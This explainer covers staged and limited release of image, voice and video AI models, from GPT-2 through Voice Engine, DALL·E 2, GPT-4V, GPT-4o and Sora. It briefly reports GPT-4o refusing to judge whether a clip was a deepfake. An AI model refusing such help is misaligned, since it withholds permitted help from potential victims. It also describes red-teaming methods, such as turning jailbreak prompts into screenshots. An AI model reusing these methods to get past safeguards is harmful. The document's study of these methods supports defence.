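# Staged and cautious release of image, audio and video AI models

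## What staged release means and how image, audio and video models differ from text models

Staged release means making an AI model, or one of its features, available in steps, to more people or with fewer limits each time, with a check between steps. Developers often apply it more strictly to images, voices and video than to text. In May 2024, for example, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began selling developers general access to GPT-4o for text and for reading images (OpenAI, *Hello GPT-4o*, 2024). Voice Engine, its model for imitating a person's voice from a 15-second recording, stayed in a limited preview, open only to a small, chosen group before any public release. The Japan Times (2024) had reported in March that about ten developers had access.

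OpenAI has since loosened the limit but still restricts copying a particular person's voice. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access to the company's custom voices but kept them to "eligible customers" on safety grounds. OpenAI's current developer guide keeps that rule for any voice copied from a recording and also requires the speaker to read out a fixed sentence of consent in a matching voice. Any customer may, however, create a new voice from a written description, such as "calm, reassuring adult". OpenAI also sells ordinary speech models for other companies to use in their software and added three in 2026 (*Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API*, 2026).

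Text, images, audio and video are modalities, and a model that takes in or produces more than one of them is multimodal. Much of the worry about the newer modalities concerns a person's likeness, meaning their recognisable face, body or voice. Voice cloning uses a sample of a person's voice to generate speech that sounds like them. A deepfake is realistic synthetic media showing a real person doing or saying something they did not. Non-consensual intimate imagery is sexual or nude imagery of a real person made or shared without their consent, including synthetic images. Text can also impersonate people, but a forged email imitates a person's name and writing style rather than their likeness.

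### GPT-2 and the origin of the term

Staged release got its name from a text model, GPT-2. OpenAI described the model on 14 February 2019, having trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, but declined to publish the full version. That version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that together form the model's weights. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses OpenAI feared: misleading news stories, impersonation, automated abuse or fake posts on social media, and spam and phishing. OpenAI released a much smaller model instead, called the decision an experiment, and said it was not sure the decision was right.

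In a May 2019 update, OpenAI defined staged release as "the gradual release of a family of models over time". The pauses were meant to give people time to assess each model, discuss it and see the effects of its release. OpenAI released the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in February, the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. (It first gave the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million.) Four research institutions studied the model during the staged release. Cornell tested whether readers believed its text, the Middlebury Institute studied its use by extremists, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied detection. Each release made the model's weights public, so anyone could run and alter them and OpenAI could not recall them. After each release, OpenAI could decide only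 whether to release the next version.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model despite some worrying results from its partners. Middlebury showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI had written in August that a working detector probably needed 99.9% or better. In Cornell's tests, readers gave text from the 355-million-parameter model a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI took the small gap between the last two scores as a reason to publish. This is an early case of reasoning from marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. If the steps between releases are small enough, though, each one will look harmless compared with the one before.

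OpenAI also reported no strong evidence of misuse. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) found that people on the forums they monitored had discussed misusing GPT-2 but showed little technical skill, and that these discussions had declined by May. They conceded that states and sophisticated criminals could be misusing the model undetected, and that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy because a motivated group could rebuild GPT-2 from the published description. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had rebuilt it.

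It is therefore hard to say what the nine-month delay achieved. The quiet could mean that the delay gave people time to prepare, or that the model was never very dangerous. MIT Technology Review reported at the time that some researchers saw the delay as a smart precaution and others as a publicity stunt, and OpenAI's findings don't show which view was right. Solaiman and colleagues expected the method to carry over to image, video and audio models, but warned that these would bring "more novel challenges".

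### Six levels of access

Irene Solaiman, that report's first author, later distinguished six levels of release, from fully closed to fully open, in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The last column of the table below adds what a developer can still undo at each level.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most a description and chosen samples | Imagen, Google's image generator, as first announced | Nothing is out yet |
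| Gradual or staged | More access at each step | Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, as first planned | Any step that has not released weights |
| Hosted | Use through a website or chat program | Midjourney, an image generator | Access, at any time |
| Cloud or API | Requests from the customer's own software | DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, seven months after its hosted launch | Access, at any time |
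| Downloadable | The weights | Stable Diffusion, once its weights were out | Nothing, in practice |
| Fully open | Weights, code and training data | Solaiman names only text models, such as BLOOM | Nothing |

Some closed models take in media but don't generate it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of Flamingo, a Google model that writes text about pictures.

A release decision stops being reversible once people can download the model instead of using it through an API. While a model runs on the developer's own machines, the developer can monitor requests, enforce rules and revoke access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces this arrangement, called "structured access", to the researcher Toby Shevlane. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody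 can decommission a model after its weights are out. Users can also more easily reconfigure it for misuse. Weights can become public sooner than the developer intended. Stability AI meant to offer Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing its weights, but someone leaked them 12 days into the hosted phase. Vetting people before they download a model is a weak substitute for API access, because approved users can pass the file on.

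Even at the reversible levels of release, a developer can withdraw the tool but not what people have already made with it. For example, a fake nude stays in circulation after the account that produced it is closed.

A model's level also doesn't show how many people can use it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) separate release (what a developer makes available) from access (what people have the money, skill and equipment to use). They estimate that running Meta's open-weight text model Llama 3.1 405B took at least $200,000 worth of graphics chips. Deepfake apps are far easier to use because their makers put a simple interface on top of an image model. People have used these apps to make intimate imagery without consent, and both the users and the victims have included minors. For likeness abuse, the arrival of an easy app may matter more than when a developer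 published the underlying model.

### What a developer can stage

GPT-2's stages were sizes of model. A company that sells access has more to vary, and the choices are largely independent of one another.

A developer can stage a release by choosing who gets access. Microsoft's access rules, for instance, require customers to register and get approval before they use its "personal voice" cloning feature. Gipiškis and colleagues write that developers usually start with a small selected group, because they can update or shut down that group's copies with little disruption, and then open access to a wider public if monitoring finds no serious problem. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists this kind of phased access as an example of a safety measure.

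A company can also choose which functions to release. An image service might generate invented faces for everyone but refuse uploaded photographs of real people. OpenAI used Voice Engine for ChatGPT's preset voices from September 2023, months before any outside partner could clone a voice with it, according to the company's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024). Companies limit the same ability in different ways. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lets users of its web console create up to 30 custom voices for free, but only business customers on its Enterprise plan can create them through the API, which would let software do so automatically.

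Restrictions by country are less precise. Solaiman gives the example of a region at war, where blocking a model would stop some disinformation but also cut off everyone with a legitimate use for it. Age rules can restrict either how old users must be or how old the people in the output may seem. OpenAI's ban on synthetic children's voices is the second kind, so it applies to adult customers too.

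Publishing the weights is a separate decision. Gipiškis and colleagues treat it as the last step in a process where the developer first offers the model through an API, looks for harmful abilities, and publishes the weights only if confident that little systemic risk remains. All the other restrictions depend on keeping the weights private, because limits on users, countries and ages are hard to enforce on a file that anyone can copy.

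### Taking in media and producing it

A model that recognises voices and a model that imitates them endanger people in different ways. The first threatens privacy: someone with a recording of a stranger could learn who is speaking. The second threatens fraud and false evidence. GPT-4o can do both, and OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) treats them as separate problems with separate remedies. (A system card is a developer's published account of a model's risks, tests and safeguards. For this one OpenAI drew on red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system produce harmful output.)

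OpenAI trained the model to refuse to identify speakers in audio input by their voices, though it may attribute the words "four score and seven years ago" to Abraham Lincoln. In OpenAI's tests, the model correctly refused in 98% of the cases where it should have, up from 83% in an early version. It answered correctly in 83% of the cases where it should have answered, up from 70%.

On rare occasions in testing, GPT-4o began to speak in the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI allowed only preset voices made with actors for output and added a classifier, a separate model that checks the audio as GPT-4o produces it and stops the reply if the voice drifts from the chosen preset. In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation.

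Audio needs some safeguards that text does not. OpenAI could reuse its text filters by running them on transcripts of what the user and the model said, which works for threats or erotic content. But a transcript is the same whoever appears to be speaking, so it cannot reveal a stolen voice. Developers can also add provenance marks to a model's output, though not to its input. These are watermarks, metadata or fingerprints showing that AI made the file and which system did. OpenAI put watermarks in Voice Engine's audio, according to its *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024).

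Outside testing suggests that refusals to analyze audio inputs are uneven. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode*, found that the model refused to identify speakers or classify their age, as OpenAI intended. On speaker verification, which means judging whether two clips come from the same person, its refusal rate varied markedly between datasets, probably because of differences in instruction wording or sound quality. It also refused to judge whether a clip was a deepfake, though doing so would help potential victims.

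### One network with some outputs switched off

Before GPT-4o, ChatGPT's voice mode used three models in sequence. One turned speech into text, a second wrote a reply, and a third read the reply aloud. The second model never received the speaker's tone and could not laugh or sing. OpenAI trained GPT-4o as a single network for text, images and audio. Developers commonly build such a network by cutting each medium into small units, such as pieces of words, patches of a picture or slices of sound, and turning each unit into numbers. The network learns patterns across all of these units, and other software converts its numerical output back into words, pixels or sound.

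A company that runs such a network on its own servers decides which conversions to offer. GPT-4o went on sale with text and images as input and only text as output, and voice followed in limited steps. Image output arrived on 25 March 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes it as able to make photorealistic pictures and transform uploaded ones. Willison (2025), in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, remarked that this had taken over ten months and that Google's Gemini had offered image output first. The wait should not be attributed to caution alone, because OpenAI said when it announced the model that the remaining modalities needed work on infrastructure and usability as well as safety, and an outsider cannot tell how much of the delay each caused.

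### Four positions

Developers, researchers and critics disagree about how to use this control, and their views fall roughly into four groups. Some would hold back image, voice and video abilities longer than text, because a convincing fake of a real person does harm immediately and later corrections can't fully undo it. Others favour iterative deployment, which means releasing early with restrictions and changing them as real use shows what goes wrong, arguing that no laboratory can foresee every misuse. Advocates of fast or open release answer that comparable tools are already in circulation, so delay hurts honest users considerably, stops few abusers and leaves power with a handful of companies. A fourth group thinks developers should judge a system by what it can do, to whom and in whose hands, rather than by whether it produces text, pictures or sound.

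## The case for holding back image, audio and video longer than text

Anyone who wants developers to hold back image, audio and video models longer than text models has to show that convincing media of a real person can do damage that writing can't, and that waiting is a sensible response. The argument has five premises. The first three are that these media can reproduce a real person's likeness, that people treat recordings as evidence, and that the same content may affect people more when they see or hear it than when they read it. The other two are that institutions need time to adapt and that nobody can easily undo a release. Those two also apply to text models, so they support a longer wait for image, audio and video models only if at least one of the first three is true.

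### The five premises

A fake can wrong the person it shows even if it deceives nobody. Suppose a student makes a nude image of a classmate and shares it with the word "fake" printed across it. No label would help, because the student has still sexualised the classmate's body without consent. *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026), which describes a speech model that can clone voices, lists synthesising a person's voice without consent as a misuse in its own right, and names "violations of personal autonomy" alongside fraud and disinformation. In BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn’t be allowed to use anyway* (2025), the technology writer Chris Smith worried not only about scammers but also about ordinary users who clone a friend's voice for fun and make it say whatever they like. The nearest equivalent in text is an obscene story about a named person, which can also be cruel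 but does not reproduce the person's face or voice.

People also treat recordings as evidence. A letter gives its writer's account of an event, but a recording seems to capture the event itself, so someone who would question an anonymous letter may accept a familiar voice. Shortly before New Hampshire's 2024 presidential primary, thousands of voters received automated calls in an AI-generated imitation of President Joe Biden's voice. OpenAI's GPT-4o system card says that if users could upload a clip of someone and have the model speak in that person's voice, fraud by impersonation could increase and false information could spread in a new way. Good fakes also give people an excuse to dismiss genuine recordings. OpenAI mostly assumed, rather than argued, that people believe recordings more than written claims. Experiments are needed to measure how much more.

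OpenAI stated the premise about hearing and seeing most directly in the same document, where it explained that it restricted erotic and violent speech because such speech "may be more evocative or harmful than the same context in text". It enforces this rule by running its text filter on a transcript of the user's request.

OpenAI based this extra rule on the effect it expected audio to have on listeners, not on weaker refusals in audio. When it converted its text safety tests into speech, GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers in 93% of cases, against 95% in text, so the model's training had carried over almost intact. But OpenAI described the effect on listeners only as a possibility and cited no experiment with listeners to support it.

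Some institutions rely on systems built when voices were hard to fake. Some banks, for instance, accept a customer's voice as proof of identity. *VALL-E 2* (2024), Microsoft's paper on a voice-cloning model, names "spoofing voice identification" as a risk. If a developer announces such a model but waits to release it, banks can change their checks before customers lose money. The delay helps only if banks use the time and criminals don't already have an equally good tool.

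Finally, releasing a model too early is harder to undo than releasing it too late. A developer can't retrieve published weights or the fakes people have already made, but it can end a delay at any time, and honest users will have lost some months of use. When nobody knows how bad the misuse will be, this favours waiting, as long as somebody uses the time to learn or prepare. The argument is weaker for a hosted model, which the company can withdraw.

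A developer can accept the premise about likeness and still publish a model. The T5Gemma-TTS researchers released their model's weights so that others could reproduce and build on the work. They urged anyone putting voice cloning into a product to consider watermarks, checks on the speaker's consent and limits on deployment, but once the weights were public they could only recommend these measures. The disagreement is about whether withholding a model would prevent enough abuse to justify the loss to research, and accepting the premise about likeness doesn't settle that by itself.

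### Voice Engine

Voice Engine, which OpenAI first developed in late 2022, is the fullest example of the argument in practice. OpenAI trained the model on recordings paired with transcripts to predict the sounds a speaker would make when reading a given text. To copy a new voice from a 15-second sample, the model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until the result resembles the speaker. Because OpenAI does not retrain the model for each speaker, copying the voice of a private person who appears in one short video takes little more effort than copying that of a celebrity with hundreds of hours of recordings.

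OpenAI tested the prototype internally on public and private voice samples. In the summer of 2023 it began showing the technology to senior policymakers in several countries and discussing the risks with them. In its products, it used the model only with professional actors' voices, first in ChatGPT and then, from November 2023, in an API with six preset voices. Late that year it started private tests of voice cloning with a small group of partners, and on 29 March 2024 it announced the limited preview.

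OpenAI described the work of five partners:

- Age of Learning, an education company, made voice-overs for children and spoken replies to students.
- HeyGen, which makes video avatars for businesses, translated speakers' words while keeping their voices and accents.
- Dimagi gave community health workers spoken feedback in languages including Swahili and Sheng, a mixed language popular in Kenya.
- Livox offered more natural voices to people who cannot speak.
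- The Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute, part of the non-profit health system Lifespan, worked with patients losing their speech. Its doctors recreated the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour from a video recorded for a school project.

The last case shows a downside of holding back. A model that can imitate a stranger from a 15-second sample can also help a patient who has no better recording.

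The partners had to get explicit and informed consent from each original speaker and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. They could not impersonate a person or organisation without consent or a legal right, and they could not build tools that let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored how the partners used the model.

OpenAI also wanted banks and other services to phase out voice as a security check for sensitive information, and governments to explore policies protecting people's voices. It called for teaching the public what AI can do, including its use for deception, and for faster progress on tracing where audio and video come from. It said developers who release synthetic voices broadly should verify that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice to the service, and should keep a "no-go voice list" to detect and block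 voices too similar to those of prominent people.

OpenAI limited access to voice cloning for a long time. In March 2025, The Decoder reported that the company's new speech models for developers offered only preset voices, although it planned to allow custom ones. By then, GPT-4o's broader abilities appeared to have replaced Voice Engine, which only a short list of partners could use in May 2025, according to BGR. OpenAI widened access to custom voices in December 2025. In September 2026, its *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* advertised them as a feature of that model, which can listen and speak at the same time. Each organisation that OpenAI has approved for cloning can create at most 20 voices from recordings.

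The present rules meet part of what OpenAI asked for in 2024. The consent recording is a form of speaker verification, though someone with another cloning tool could try to fake it. In its developer guide, OpenAI tells customers who create a voice from a description not to request an imitation of a named person or public figure. The guide contains no mention of a list that would detect such voices automatically, though OpenAI may use one without publicizing it. Salama mentioned none of the four social changes when announcing the wider access. OpenAI may have decided that society was better prepared, that its safeguards were good enough, or that customers wanted the product, but the announcement does not show which of these mattered most.

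### Models that Google, Meta and Microsoft withheld

Google withheld Imagen for reasons that went well beyond likeness. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), which announced that there would be no code release or public demo, mentioned harassment and misinformation but discussed the training data at much greater length. Part of that data came from LAION-400M, a collection of web images in which an outside audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Google's own early tests suggested that Imagen tended to depict people with lighter skin and matched professions to Western gender stereotypes.

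Imagen was also worse at drawing people than other things. When raters compared its pictures with real ones for photorealism, they preferred Imagen's 39.2% of the time, and 43.6% when the researchers left out pictures with people. The model Google held back therefore could not make perfect fakes of real people. Much of Google's case for holding it back was about bias in data scraped from the web, which also affects text models, and the researchers noted that Imagen inherited some of its biases from the language model inside it. Google has since offered image generation to the public through Gemini.

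Meta's decision to withhold a speech generator is closer to the argument about likeness. In June 2023 the company described the system in *Voicebox* (2023) but kept the model and code private because of the potential for misuse. Six months later it published research on a successor, *Audiobox* (2023), which names misinformation and impersonation as risks and reports tests of watermarking as a remedy. Audiobox can create a voice from a written description, without copying an existing person's. This removes much of the likeness problem while keeping uses such as audiobooks and film characters. OpenAI's rules for custom voices now make a similar distinction between invented voices and copies of real ones.

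Microsoft held back two models in 2024. One was VASA-1, which generates video of a talking face in time with an audio track. *VASA-1* (2024) acknowledges that people could use the method to impersonate others. It adds that the videos still contained identifiable flaws, and that a detector trained on them told real from generated videos with 97.8% accuracy. If one video in a thousand were fake and the detector erred equally often on real and fake videos, it would still raise about 22 false alarms for every fake it caught.

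The researchers were also using VASA-1's output to train more general detectors, which is a practical reason to build a model without releasing it. They continued this work with *VASA-3D* (2025), which builds a three-dimensional talking head from a single image. They reported that their detectors could easily spot its videos and said they were examining uses such as an AI tutor or coworker.

The other was VALL-E 2, the voice-cloning model whose authors had warned about voice identification. Microsoft called it "purely a research project" and said it had no plans to put it in a product or expand public access. The researchers assumed in their experiments that the speaker had agreed to the copying. They wrote that any wider use should include a way to confirm the speaker's approval and a model that detects synthetic speech.

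Microsoft nevertheless sells voice cloning. Besides the "personal voice" feature for approved customers, its cloud service for developers offers speech models with what Microsoft calls "custom voice uploads". The company thus kept one powerful research model from the public while selling the same kind of ability under rules it could enforce.

### Explicit text without explicit pictures or sound

OpenAI again planned to treat text differently from other media when it considered allowing sexual content in ChatGPT. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for verified adults. In March 2026, Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the mode would permit lewd text but no explicit images, audio or video. A company spokesperson described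 the result as smut, not pornography. The restriction fits the reasoning in the GPT-4o system card, although Engadget did not report OpenAI's reason for it.

The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* reported on 26 March 2026, drawing on the Financial Times, that OpenAI had then postponed the text version indefinitely as well. Engineers had found that models trained on data with sexual content also described illegal acts such as incest and bestiality, and this output was hard to filter out. All eight members of OpenAI's council on wellbeing and AI had reportedly warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access the mode. At one point, OpenAI's age-prediction system misclassified about 12% of underage users as adults, which would have given access to roughly 12 million of the around 100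 million teenagers using ChatGPT each week.

Images still played a part in the decision. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reported that investors were alarmed after xAI's chatbot Grok generated child sexual abuse material. After xAI issued a safety fix, users could still make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the text mode still had no launch date by September.

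The plan suggests that OpenAI considered explicit pictures and sound riskier than explicit text. Its failure shows that a text feature can also be too risky to release, for reasons unrelated to anyone's likeness, such as emotional dependence and access by minors.

### Whether withholding a model is publicity

Sceptics suspect that companies announce powerful models and then withhold them mainly as advertising. The announcement brings news coverage, withholding the model makes the company look responsible and its technology look powerful, and outsiders can't test either impression. For example, Google's Imagen paper reported that human raters preferred Imagen's images to those of four rival systems, but readers could not then try the model themselves.

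OpenAI's handling of Voice Engine gave the sceptics some grounds for doubt. Fortune's *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone's voice* (2024), an Associated Press story, noted that OpenAI had applied to trademark the name ten days before the announcement, which suggested plans for a business in speech recognition and voice assistants. The story added that OpenAI had also shown Sora, its video generator, without releasing it widely. The Next Web later wrote that the company has a habit of announcing something ambitious, running into difficulties it might have expected, and presenting its retreat as prudent research.

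A trademark application shows that a company means to sell a product, but the company may still want to delay the sale because it thinks the product isn't safe yet. The announcement is also useful in itself if institutions need time to prepare, because a bank can't prepare for voice cloning it has never heard of. The trademark and the press coverage are therefore not enough to distinguish caution from marketing, and the company's conduct before and after the announcement is better evidence.

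A cautious developer would state release conditions that outsiders can check, and release the model only after meeting them. It would use the delay, for instance, to train detectors or to let independent researchers test the model and publish their findings. It would also keep the restrictions even after losing customers and press attention. If a company drops its limits shortly after a rival's launch without adding a new safeguard, commercial motives are the more likely explanation. Internal records would be the most direct evidence of motive, especially if they showed safety staff delaying a product that sales staff were ready to launch.

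Even a real delay may have causes other than safety. The Financial Times' sources said some OpenAI investors saw "relatively small upside" in erotic chat given the risk to the company's reputation. Imagen's problems with depicting people were partly about image quality, and a company might hold back an unfinished product regardless of its views on misuse.

By these tests, Voice Engine looks more like caution than advertising. OpenAI was already briefing policymakers more than six months before it told the public, which suggests it wasn't seeking publicity, although companies also brief officials to win influence. More than two years after the announcement, it still limits voice cloning from recordings, despite demand for the feature. The weakest part of its record is the list of social changes. OpenAI attached no dates or measures to them, so nobody outside the company can tell whether its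 conditions had been met when it widened access.

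## The case for releasing in limited steps and learning from use

OpenAI kept voice cloning in a limited preview for about 21 months, but it moved faster with most of its other image, voice and video models. It let a small group try each model first, released it to the public within a year with some features switched off, and later switched some of them on. Supporters of this policy, called iterative deployment, can accept that convincing fakes of real people are dangerous and still argue that a company learns how dangerous they are, and which safeguards work, by letting people use a restricted version.

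### Why release before all the risks are known

Tests inside a company miss much of what people will do with a model. For some of its GPT-4o tests, OpenAI used Voice Engine to read existing text tests aloud, and it acknowledged that such recordings might not represent real users, who vary their intonation, have background noise and talk over one another. In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* stated the principle of learning from "iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles".

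Earlier releases also supply material for later tests. ChatGPT's users had worked hard to find prompts that got round its safeguards. When OpenAI prepared GPT-4 to read images, it turned a large set of these prompts into screenshots to see whether they worked as pictures, according to its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023). A filter that checks only typed words can't catch a forbidden question inside a photograph, so OpenAI added software that reads the text in images.

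Supporters also argue that people and institutions adapt to a technology only after they have encountered it. In an early statement of the policy, OpenAI wrote that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening and to write regulation "while the stakes are relatively low". *Sora is here* (2024) similarly says that OpenAI launched its video generator "to give society time to explore its possibilities" and to develop norms and safeguards.

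Advocates of limited release and advocates of holding back both argue that society needs to prepare for these models. OpenAI used this argument for opposite decisions in 2024. In March it withheld Voice Engine and asked banks and governments to prepare, and in December it released Sora so that people could begin preparing. The decisions are compatible if an early version is good enough to teach people about the technology but too weak to do much damage. Sora may have met that condition for fake news footage, because at launch it often got physics wrong and struggled with long, complex actions. The condition is much harder to meet for sexual deepfakes, because even a clumsy one can hurt the person it shows.

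A company can also start with strict limits and relax them as evidence comes in. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, described this as "erring on the side of caution in the face of uncertainty" and later "relaxing constraints with more evidence". Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on how its models behave, gave a reason not to wait too long. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Jang argued that staff easily imagine the worst use of a feature but rarely count the good uses that never happen because they blocked it.

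OpenAI argues that the right approach to release depends on how AI progresses. If powerful AI were to arrive in one jump, developers could practise for it only by treating present systems "with outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as the company now says it did with GPT-2. If progress is gradual, developers learn from each system how to make the next one safe, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

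Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and a co-author of its GPT-2 report, accused the company of rewriting its history. Fortune (2025) reported his argument that OpenAI's post subtly shifts the burden of proof, favouring release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps and studied it between them, which fits badly with the contrast the company draws between that release and its later approach. In a 2026 statement, Altman called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced but said it led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. Brundage's point about the burden of proof matters more than the history, because a company that learns by releasing models also has to decide what evidence would make it stop.

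### DALL·E 2 and its rules on faces

In February 2022, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in DALL·E 2. One of their main suggestions, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, was to release the model only to trusted users at first. OpenAI agreed and gave early access to about 400 people, including its own employees. Over the next five months, it admitted more users and loosened its rules on faces, though not always at the same time.

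| 2022 | Who could use DALL·E 2 | Rule on faces |
|---|---|---|
| April | About 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, besides staff | OpenAI asks users not to share realistic faces |
| May | Up to 1,000 more people a week from the waitlist | Same request |
| June | Same weekly intake | Users may share realistic faces the model has invented |
| July | OpenAI starts inviting 1 million people and selling extra credits | Filters reject uploads of realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures |
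| September | Anyone who signs up | Users may upload and edit photographs with faces |

OpenAI published data on violations before the May step. Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, reported that users had made more than 3 million images. Of the images they downloaded or shared publicly, fewer than 0.05% were flagged as possible violations, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flagged, which is at most about 15 confirmed violations per 100,000 images downloaded or shared. This figure excludes violations that the flagging missed, and it covers a small, invited group who probably behaved better than the million people OpenAI invited next.

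OpenAI gave less evidence for later steps. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* covered the June change and called the May figures encouraging. In July, OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) listed more accurate filters, monitoring by people and software, and a fix for bias, but no new rate of misuse. OpenAI had tested the bias fix internally, and users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. In the post that introduced the fix, OpenAI also described wider access as a way to learn more about real use. On that reasoning, the company needs evidence to justify widening access but also gains evidence by doing so.

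The change to face editing in September shows how a developer can learn from users. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022) quoted OpenAI as saying that people missed trying outfits and hairstyles on themselves and editing the backgrounds of family photos. A reconstructive surgeon had been using the model to help patients visualise results. A rule against realistic faces had blocked these uses as well as deepfakes.

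The benefits were concrete, but the evidence on risk was vague. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people's faces* (2022) relayed OpenAI's statement that it had built "new detection and response techniques" against misuse. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), published later that month, repeated the claim. It reported over 1.5 million users and over 2 million images a day, but not how often the new techniques caught misuse. OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) reported more than 3 million users by November, when the company opened the model to other companies' software.

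### GPT-4's image input

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022 and released its text abilities to the public first. In March 2023 it gave access to the model's image-reading ability to Be My Eyes, which makes tools for blind and low-vision people. Nearly 200 of them tested Be My AI, a service that described photographs from their phones, until early August. By September the group had grown to 16,000 people, who requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day.

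The testers found that the model made basic mistakes with great confidence. One person reported that it had described an item that was not on the menu. Be My Eyes noticed fewer and milder errors as the trial went on, but it still warned people not to use the service to read prescriptions, check for allergens or cross a street.

OpenAI also ran a three-month trial with more than 1,000 other testers and examined a sample of their prompts from July and August. It looked for attempts to identify people, get medical advice or solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated software. About 20% of the sampled prompts were requests for a general explanation or description, including questions such as "who is this?"

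The main dispute of the trial was over what the model should tell testers about people, because a tool that names a stranger from a photograph would help a stalker. OpenAI disabled descriptions of people and blurred their faces, The Decoder reported. Jonathan Mosen, a blind tester who had called the tool "extraordinary", was disappointed to lose information about faces, according to ID Tech Wire's *OpenAI Restricts GPT-4’s Facial Recognition Capabilities*.

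Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) distinguished identifying people from describing their faces, two things the restriction had treated alike. Identifying people raises difficult legal questions, but describing faces lets blind people check their own appearance or enjoy family photographs, as sighted people do. OpenAI accepted the distinction and said it was designing a way for Be My Eyes to describe faces without naming anyone.

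When OpenAI made image input broadly available on 25 September 2023, the model refused to identify people in pictures, state their age or race, or guess at things a photograph can't show, such as someone's job. ID Tech Wire reported that the model had still identified public figures during the trial, which means the rules became stricter as the audience grew. OpenAI published its account of the trials on the day of the broad release, so outsiders couldn't comment on it before the launch. The trials are still one of the best examples of limited release working, because ordinary use exposed both a risk and a drawback of the first attempt to remove it. Laboratory testers would probably have missed the drawback if none of them were blind.

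### GPT-4o's voice mode

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it held back the model's audio features, which it said presented "a variety of novel risks". More than 100 outside red teamers, who came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them, tested the model in four phases from early March to late June.

| Phase | Testers | State of the model | Input and output | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
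| 1 | 10 | Early, still in development | Text and audio in; text and audio out | Single exchanges in an internal tool |
| 2 | 30 | Early safeguards | Text, audio and images in; text and audio out | Single and longer exchanges in an internal tool |
| 3 | 65 | Improved safeguards | Text, audio and images in; all three out | Longer exchanges in an internal tool |
| 4 | 65 | Near-final versions | Audio and video in; audio out | Live conversation in the iPhone app |

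This was a small-scale staged release, with more people, more modalities and more realistic conditions as the safeguards matured. The testers looked for problems including impersonation, fraud, private information, guesses about a speaker's character and emotional attachment. OpenAI turned their findings into repeatable, scored tests, and sometimes generated extra examples of a problem they had found. But even in the fourth phase, the testers were recruits following a brief, and none were using the app to defraud a relative or relieve their own loneliness.

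OpenAI next ran a small trial, or alpha, among subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. It had planned to start the trial in late June but postponed it by a month, partly, VentureBeat reported, to improve the model's ability to "detect and refuse certain content". OpenAI limited alpha users to the preset voices and, as a precaution against copying copyrighted music, instructed the model not to sing at all.

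OpenAI published the system card on 8 August, and its fault notice *Advanced Voice inaccessible to some alpha users* (2024) confirms that the alpha was still running in mid-September. The company therefore published its risk findings before it widened access. However, these findings came from the red teaming and internal tests, and the card does not cover how alpha users behaved.

### Sora

OpenAI announced Sora in February 2024 and gave it the longest trial of these models. The *Sora System Card* (2024) reports that more than 300 early users in over 60 countries made more than 500,000 requests over nine months. Many of the users were artists, designers and film-makers. Outside testers tried an unprotected version early in the year. From September, red teamers in nine countries tested the product itself and checked more than 15,000 generations.

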